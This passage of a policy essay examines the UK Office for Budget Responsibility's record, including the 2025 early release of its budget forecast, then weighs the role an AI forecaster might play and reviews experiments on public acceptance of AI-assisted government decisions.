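Nobody can say how much of this the missing forecast caused, because the tax cuts were large, interest rates were already rising around the world, and the pension funds' selling made everything worse. Investors lacked an independent account of what the tax cuts would cost, from people who could see the government's figures. They are unlikely to have missed the forecast for its accuracy, since the OBR's March 2022 forecast underestimated that year's borrowing by £29 billion and plenty of private forecasts were about as good. Refusing to publish the forecast also suggested that ministers expected to dislike it.

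Parliament responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. Ministers must now ask the OBR for an assessment before announcing permanent measures that cost at least 1% of GDP, about £29 billion on 2024–25 figures. If they don't ask, the OBR has to produce one anyway. Temporary responses to emergencies are exempt. A minister later told the Commons that this "fiscal lock" meant the OBR "could never be sidelined", according to Parallel Parliament's *OBR* (2025).

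That is a little too strong, since a later parliament could repeal the Act and a chancellor could keep a package just below the threshold. The Act also does not stop ministers from cutting taxes after an unfavourable forecast. It requires a forecast but leaves the decision to them, much like the proposal to require US intelligence analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement.

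### November 2025: a forecast that came out early

The OBR publishes its main report when the chancellor finishes the budget speech, so that everyone who trades government bonds gets the information at the same time. On 26 November 2025, the report became accessible early. A web developer had uploaded it that morning to what everyone involved thought was a private area of the OBR's website, but its web address followed the same pattern as earlier ones, so anyone could guess it (BBC, 2025).

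The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security agency, reconstructed what happened from the server logs. According to its *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), someone's software had been trying the file's address every minute or so since the previous afternoon, with two long breaks. It succeeded at 11:35. Six minutes later Reuters published how much the budget would raise in taxes, almost two hours before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, finished speaking. The OBR's staff found out from a journalist. They struggled to remove the file because so many people were trying to open the site. They renamed the file at 12:07, but copies on other servers remained available.

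The OBR's non-executive members investigated within days, with help from the security centre's former head. They found that a wrongly configured website, rather than a hostile attack or deliberate leak, had caused the early release, which they called the worst failure in the OBR's history. They counted 43 early downloads. The centre later obtained fuller logs and counted at least 24,701, nearly all after Reuters had broken the story. It also found that the March 2025 report had been opened early 16 times. It could not check earlier reports because the logs no longer existed, so some traders may have had an advantage for years.

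Richard Hughes, the chair, resigned on 1 December, the day the first inquiry reported (Civil Service World, *OBR chair Richard Hughes quits over Budget-document bungle*). The failure was procedural. A website failure let people read the report early, but this didn't affect the accuracy of its forecasts. No chair has resigned over an inaccurate forecast, even one that missed borrowing by £65 billion. This difference seems reasonable, because forecasters can't prevent wars and pandemics but can control who sees their work first.

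The OBR had kept its own website outside the government's network to show that it was independent of the Treasury, according to Westminster Brief's *OBR*. The security centre recommended moving the OBR's reports to the government's main site, which is safer, and in March 2026 the Treasury published the forecast on the OBR's behalf. The change helped the OBR treat all readers equally, but it also made the OBR rely on the ministry whose plans it checks.

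### Who is in charge of the budget?

Some critics think the OBR has too much power for an unelected body. MacNae (2025), in *The OBR is always wrong*, complains that "making economic policy by forecast" is driving Britain in circles. MacNae compares the forecasts with weather forecasts, which people sensibly trust less the further ahead they look. Conservative Way Forward, a campaign group on the right, attacks what it calls "the OBR orthodoxy". So distrust of the OBR isn't limited to one party.

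Their best evidence is how much small revisions matter. In 2025 the OBR lowered its forecast of yearly productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%, which makes the forecast economy about 1.5% smaller after five years. On the figures for 2024–25, 1.5% of GDP is about £44 billion. The government collects about 39% of GDP, so it would lose roughly £17 billion a year, close to the £16 billion downgrade that an MP cited in the Commons. Yet the revision was less than half the OBR's average error in forecasting growth five years ahead.

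The same MP, quoted by Parallel Parliament, said that the forecast of 31 October 2025 had left the government £4.2 billion of headroom, the margin by which it expects to meet its target. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors in such forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £40 billion. The government would then have a 54% chance of meeting its target. A revision that removed £5 billion of headroom would lower the chance only to 49%, but the forecast would now show the government missing its target, and the chancellor might raise taxes on millions of people as a result.

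This is a real problem, but the OBR did not create it. Ministers choose the target, the year in which it applies and how much headroom to leave. According to WiredGov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*, a House of Lords committee in April 2026 called the OBR an impartial referee of the government's "self-imposed rules" and rejected the idea that it polices policy, since ministers are free to disagree with it. Ministers could leave enough headroom that small revisions would rarely matter, but they seldom do. In October 2026 the government again met its target by a margin that was small compared with the risks, according to the OBR's *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (2026).

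Defenders also argue that the constraint is worth having. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), a submission to the Treasury Committee from the Resolution Foundation think tank, cites evidence that independent fiscal institutions reduce government borrowing costs. If so, a chancellor who accepts the OBR's scrutiny has more money to spend on things voters want. This is a good argument for keeping the OBR, but it would not persuade someone who objects to bond investors having so much influence.

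The critics have already won some changes. Conservative Way Forward complained that the OBR's yearly evaluations covered only short-term forecasts, and since 2025 they have also covered forecasts made five years ahead. The law now requires the OBR to judge the government against its target once a year instead of twice, so small forecast revisions can force policy changes less often.

People can also argue with the OBR because it publishes its methods. The New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, says the OBR underestimates how much public spending boosts growth. The OBR's published starting assumption is that £10 billion of extra investment adds £10 billion to demand in the first year and £8.3 billion in the second, fading to nothing by the sixth, while a £10 billion tax cut adds only £3.3 billion in the first year. The OBR tested these assumptions against the large spending increase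 of October 2024. It had forecast growth of 2% for 2025, including about 0.6 points from the budget, but the economy grew by 1.4%. It concluded that its assumptions were probably not too low. The OBR admits that one year is thin evidence, because nobody knows how the economy would have done without the budget. Still, the think tank got a numerical answer to its criticism, which a trader on a futarchy market would never have to give.

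### What an AI model could and could not do

The OBR's published plans for improving its forecasts don't include an AI forecaster. Its priorities for 2026 are better equations for investment and fuel prices, new trade models and wider use of a commercial model of the world economy. It has studied AI mainly for its possible effect on productivity. The CDC has gone further by scoring AI-written models of influenza alongside its own ensemble.

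An AI model could easily meet the duty to measure its own accuracy, as long as it made its forecasts in advance. Tests on past years would be unreliable, partly because statisticians revise GDP for years afterwards, and a model tested on the revised figures would have the same unfair advantage as Google's epidemic model. Explaining the errors would be harder. The OBR could split its £65 billion miss into policy changes, economic surprises and its own misjudgements because it forecasts each tax and each kind of spending separately. An AI would have to forecast these parts too, because the error in a single borrowing figure could not be broken down this way.

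Government promises create a more basic conflict between accuracy and the OBR's job. For more than a decade, chancellors have said fuel duty would rise with inflation and then frozen or cut it. An AI optimized only for accuracy would predict another freeze. It would probably be right, but the OBR has to assume the government will do what it says, because its job is to show whether the government's stated plans add up. An official forecast that ministers would break their promises would also draw the OBR into politics. The AI could instead forecast what would happen if the stated policy went ahead, but AI forecasters have been weaker at conditional questions.

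Impartiality would depend mostly on who ran the model. If the Treasury ran it, it could ask the same question in many slightly different ways and publish the answer it liked best, which would bring back the problem the OBR was set up to solve. The OBR would need to set the wording, the model version and the number of runs before each forecast, and publish them afterwards. It would also have to run the model on secure computers, because it sees budget measures weeks before the public does. After its November 2025 forecast became available online before the Budget speech, the OBR could hardly justify sending those measures to an outside company without strong safeguards.

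An AI model could not answer to Parliament in the way the law intends. It could reply to MPs' written questions, but MPs could not judge its personal independence before appointing it, and it would have no job to lose. Hughes took responsibility for a website he had not built, and in February 2026 he appeared before MPs again to discuss the OBR's future (Treasury Committee, *The OBR*, 2026, transcript). If an AI wrote the forecast, one of the OBR's three leaders would still have to sign it and be able to defend it.

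AI could still do useful work for the OBR. The OBR says it has limited resources to keep its models up to date, and AI could help write and test them, as it has with epidemic models. AI could also run hundreds of scenarios for an energy shock like those of 2022 and 2026, when the OBR has usually had time for only a few. The OBR's yearly evaluation already compares its forecasts with those of outside forecasters, so adding an AI forecaster would cost little. MPs could then ask the OBR's leaders why their forecasts differed from the AI's and, in later years, which had been more accurate.

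## Whether people accept decisions made with AI: the experiments

The OBR has open methods and a legal mandate, and many people still think it has too much power. Researchers can measure how many people object to an official body and why, and in recent years they have run many experiments on whether people see a decision as legitimate when an AI helps make it. Few of these experiments concern forecasts. Participants usually judge decisions about budgets, welfare claims, bail or loans, so the results are only indirect evidence of how the public would react if a health ministry used an AI forecaster to help decide when to close schools.

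### How researchers measure acceptance

Most of the experiments use vignettes, short descriptions of a decision. Researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions, for example one in which a minister decides and one in which an AI does, and ask how fair the process was. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the average answers can be attributed to the change in the story.

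In conjoint experiments, participants repeatedly choose between two deciders that vary at random in several features, such as error rate. Researchers then use a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Suppose people are 0.8 percentage points less likely to choose a decider for each extra error it makes per hundred decisions, and 4 points less likely if it is an AI. They would then prefer an AI to a human if the AI made more than five fewer errors per hundred decisions.

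Other researchers study losers' consent, which is whether people accept a decision that went against them. Parents who wanted the schools closed will probably approve of any procedure that closes them, so the procedure's legitimacy depends more on what the other parents think.

### An AI that decides and an AI that advises

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, gave 572 people in a German online panel a text of about 250 words on how the European Union sets its annual budget. In one version politicians decided, in another an AI decided, and in the third an AI made proposals that politicians then passed. Every version showed the same pie chart of spending. Participants rated the process and its results on five-point scales. The table shows roughly how many points each version with an AI gained or lost compared with politicians alone:

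| Rating | AI proposes, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| The process was fair and appropriate | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| The budget will achieve its goals | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| I accept the decision | +0.03 | −0.35 |

Participants gave significantly lower ratings on every question when an AI decided alone. When an AI only advised, the ratings differed significantly on just one question, whether citizens had a say. The effects were small. The largest was the drop in ratings of whether citizens had a say when the AI decided alone, which explains about 6% of the variation in the answers. The budget was identical in all three versions, so participants thought it less likely to achieve its goals only because an AI had chosen it.

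The drop for the advisory AI is odd, because citizens have as much say when politicians take advice as when they don't. Participants rated their say under politicians alone at only 1.90 out of 5. They rated the advisory version almost as automated as the version without politicians (4.16 against 4.52), so they may have expected politicians to approve whatever the AI proposed. A ministry that keeps the final decision might therefore have to show that it sometimes rejects the forecast. The sample was better educated than the public, and the experiment took place in April 2019, before most people had used a chatbot.

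Acceptance of AI in decisions seems to have fallen around the time chatbots arrived. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and again in the summer of 2023. The share who found the use of AI in various decisions "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but other events may also have affected opinions, which may have changed again since 2023. In representative surveys in six countries published in October 2025, a strong majority still preferred human decision-makers. Briefly describing the data behind the algorithm reduced that majority by 11 percentage points.

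People sometimes prefer an algorithm to a human decision-maker. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan 2024), participants earned money by doing tasks, and then a human or an algorithm redistributed the earnings between pairs of them. The experiment had over 200 participants from Britain and Germany, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Ruled by robots research reveals people prefer AI to make decisions*. More than 60% chose the algorithm, though worries about human bias did not explain the choice. Participants nevertheless rated the humans' decisions more favourably. The human was an unelected stranger, so the result is better evidence about the appeal of a neutral referee than about replacing a minister with an algorithm.

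People also treat AI advice and AI action differently in their own lives. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, an experiment from November 2026, participants were significantly more likely to refuse any AI when considering whether to let it act for them than when seeking only its advice on the same task. They also moved towards AI advisers that recommended the decision they favoured, even if the advisers' reasons did not reflect their values. If a forecaster often gives unwelcome news, some of its critics will probably be reacting to the news itself.

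### Explanations, human review and appeals

People say they want explanations. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Representative samples in both countries rated the importance of understanding an AI's decisions at about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations mattered more to people when the stakes were high or the AI was rationing something scarce, such as vaccines. In one study with 170 participants, people wanted explanations about as much from an AI that only made recommendations as from one that made the decisions. An advisory forecaster would therefore still need to publish its reasoning.

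In the EU budget experiment, the politicians' approval removed most of the loss in perceived fairness. *From institutional trust to AI adoption*, a study of public services in China, reviews research that similarly suggests support for automation in government depends partly on whether people can see that somebody supervises the system. The research also suggests that support declines as automation moves into sensitive decisions about permits.

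A right of appeal had little effect on people's preferences in the most direct test. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked 1,462 people in Britain whether an AI or a public servant should decide claims for Universal Credit, the country's main welfare benefit, on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some participants also read that claimants could ask for redress if they thought a rejection was unfair. These participants believed that an appeal was possible, but their preferences did not differ significantly from those of the other participants (p = 0.21).

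Perhaps the others assumed they could appeal anyway, as people can against most official decisions in Britain. An appeal also takes time, which is hard on someone who needs the money now. A ministry still needs appeals, because parents whose children's school has closed are owed an answer even if an appeals office doesn't improve the ministry's poll ratings.

Dong and colleagues also found that benefit claimants, the people most affected by the AI, were less willing than others to let it decide. The gap was 5.7 points in the British sample, about half of whom were claiming Universal Credit, and 5.9 points in a representative American sample of 987 people. People who weren't claiming benefits overestimated how willing claimants were, by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, even though the British participants could earn money by guessing correctly. Knowing a claimant, or having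 claimed other benefits in the past, did not noticeably improve their guesses.

These gaps are small but all run in the same direction. A ministry that polled the whole country about automatic school closures would mostly hear from people without children at school, so it should also poll parents separately, especially those who can't work from home.

### Whether accuracy wins people over

Psychologists studied trust in algorithms long before they studied AI in government. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, with money depending on the result. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when it had clearly outperformed the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described the opposite, algorithm appreciation,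 after finding that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

The two findings are compatible. People may start out with high expectations of an algorithm and lose confidence when they see it fail. This is a problem for probability forecasts because they often look wrong. If an AI forecaster gives a 30% chance of an outbreak and the outbreak happens, many people will think it made a mistake.

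*Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2019) is one of the few studies to test trust in public forecasts. Its experiments covered predictions of world events and of whether offenders would commit another crime. People trusted an algorithm's advice at least as much as advice from other sources, and they trusted a combination of an expert and a computer most. These results favour a forecasting body that pools people and AI, although that combination may not be the most accurate.

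People usually choose accuracy when they have to give up something else for it. Nussberger and colleagues gave participants a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In a representative American sample of 1,344 people, the average answer was closer to the accurate end. High stakes had made people want explanations more, but they also made people slightly more willing to give up explanations for accuracy. The slider's design favoured accuracy, though, because hardly anyone would want a vaccine programme run by an AI that was always wrong. A ministry is more likely to choose between two forecasters whose Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.11, and the study doesn't show whether people would give up an explanation for so small a gain.

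Results were more mixed when people had longer to discuss the question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two five-day citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members. The jurors preferred accuracy in medical cases, but in other cases they valued explanations as much or more. It is hard to predict what such a jury would say about closing schools during an epidemic, a medical measure that mostly affects education.

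In a much larger experiment, people put overall accuracy ahead of equal treatment. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between decision-makers who granted loans or released defendants before trial. In the loan scenario, each extra percentage point of defaults made people 4.3 percentage points less likely to choose a decision-maker. Each extra point of difference between the rates at which white and minority applicants were wrongly refused made them 0.8 points less likely. In the bail scenario, people valued closing a 20-point gap between the two groups' error rates about as much as cutting both rates by three points.

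Participants had to work out the gap themselves from two numbers in a table, so they may have overlooked it. Even so, the result should worry anyone who expects public opinion to protect minorities from an accurate but uneven forecaster. Participants also preferred humans to machines on average, even after Bansak and Paulson accounted for performance, though opinions varied a lot. In the British welfare experiment, an AI as fast and accurate as public servants scored 45.4 out of 100, a little below the neutral point.

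Saying you trust an adviser is also different from acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a real-money donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. But donations did not differ between the three groups.

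This bears on the argument that a less accurate public decision could work better than an expert one because more people would cooperate with it. Donating after a chat is very different from keeping children at home for a month. Still, if trust ratings don't predict even a donation, they are weak evidence about whether families would obey a closure that a machine had recommended. The best test would be to measure attendance after real closures that officials had decided on in different ways.

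Small changes in a questionnaire can also change the ratings. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports a recruitment experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. People who first thought about AI were more critical of human recruiters, and those who first thought about discrimination by humans worried less about discrimination by AI. A ministry could therefore get a more favourable poll on AI by first asking people about politicians.

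### Losers' consent

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of losers' consent involving AI. The researchers asked 181 American workers with a mix of political views to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, considering race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones. Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against their vote.

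The researchers tested two tools. One was an AI interviewer that spoke with participants for about 45 minutes about their lives, work and opinions. The other was a chart that showed each interviewee as a small figure. A language model placed the figures by predicting from the interviews how strongly each person would support the proposal, and its predictions matched people's stated positions 82% of the time. Viewers had to open three profiles, one each for a person with low, medium and high support. For each profile, they could listen to clips of the person talking about relevant experiences, and they had to guess how that person would vote.

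One group used both tools, one had only the interview, one saw only the chart, and one simply voted and learned the result. Each group had between 42 and 48 people. This is what the chart did for people who had not taken the interview, measured in standard deviations:

| Participants' answers | Effect of the chart | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
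| I trust the process | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| I would abide by the decision | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| My input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Support for the policy itself | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

The first two effects are large, given that people spent only a few minutes with a chart. The effects on abiding by the decision and on feeling that one's input mattered are smaller and less certain (p = 0.06 for both). The chart hardly changed people's views of the policies, so they trusted the process more but disagreed with the result about as much as before. They also respected their opponents more, but were not clearly more willing to talk to them.

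The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but had little effect on most other answers. It also weakened the effect of the chart, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53) among people who had taken the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants had invested more in the process and so resented losing more. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because the interviewed participants had come back for a second session a week later, while the others were new recruits. Either way, a ministry that invites parents to give evidence for an hour and then closes their school may find them harder to satisfy than parents it never asked.

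In follow-up interviews with 22 participants, several wanted reasons as well as numbers. One complained that majority support was "not a reason" because it did not show whether the policy was good. Others wanted a way to amend a proposal or vote again. Participants were generally happy for AI to collect and summarise opinions but did not want it to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high.

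The experiment also shows that a process can seem legitimate when it is not. To put every participant on the losing side, the researchers chose which profiles each person saw, so that supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. Two participants were rightly suspicious. One, who had no chart, suspected that the vote was "rigged". The other, who had seen the chart, wondered whether the percentages were real but felt reassured after hearing their own recording. The deception was reasonable in an experiment, but a dishonest government could use the same kind of display to win consent to a result it had fixed in advance.

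Billen and Bernhard-Rump's *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers?* found a weaker effect in a larger, more realistic German experiment. In it, 1,552 people held online discussions about euthanasia or alcohol sales for ten days and then voted. Winners accepted the result more than losers did, but the gap was smaller among people who thought the discussion had included diverse views. An AI feature that prompted people to reply to opposing views tended to make the discussion seem more diverse, though the overall effects were modest. People who already accept losing may also be quicker to see a discussion as diverse.

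The most useful lesson for the health ministry is probably that people want to see how a decision was made when it goes against them. Before closing schools, the ministry could publish the forecast, the threshold and accounts from families on both sides. Unlike the researchers' chart, these accounts would have to show what people really said.

### Who answers for a decision made with AI

Officials generally use AI for advice. In a 2025 interview study, *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, one participant called AI recommendations "just another piece of information for decision-makers to consider" and thought personal stories and past experience usually swayed people more. Official forecasters such as the OBR are similarly cautious about using AI.

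Legal scholars worry that an algorithm's advice changes who is responsible for a decision. An official can blame the algorithm for a bad decision if they followed its advice, but not if they rejected it. There is some evidence that officials respond to this incentive. The economist Alex Albright found that when a risk algorithm recommended leniency, Kentucky judges were about 50% more likely to make a lenient bail decision in borderline cases.

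People seem less willing to excuse officials who use algorithms than scholars fear. Researchers gave about 2,800 Americans a story about a judge who released a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed the judge slightly more if an algorithm had recommended release than if the judge had decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. If the algorithm had recommended jail and the judge had ignored it, the increase was about 6% of the scale. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from an algorithm. In a follow-up sample, an algorithm's advice made no significant difference to blame. A minister who closed schools needlessly on an algorithm's advice could therefore expect voters to blame her about as much as if she had acted alone.

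Officials may try to shift the blame anyway. Nussberger and colleagues describe a Covid-19 vaccination plan that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. In the Netherlands, a biased system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accused thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in 2021. The resignation held ministers to account, but only after the harm was done. The CRAFT guidelines' rule that a named person must answer for each decision would at least settle responsibility in advance.

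Human decisions without AI often lack this kind of accountability too. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026), a former British government insider, recalls seeing "four blokes from the same school" make policy overnight in Downing Street over pizza. Gilbert's main example is a £3.7 billion probation reform in 2014, which paid private companies by results. The government introduced it without a pilot and over the objections of probation staff. Reoffending data took two years to arrive and could not show which company had done well, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Gilbert complains that by the time anyone can tell whether such a policy has worked, the people responsible have often moved on.

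Most of the experiments compare AI with a human who appears to decide carefully, so they probably make human decision-making look better than it often is. They also leave out the dated record that a forecasting body could add to either kind of decision. If the ministry had to publish the forecast it received and its reasons for following or rejecting it, parents could later see what the minister knew when she closed the schools.
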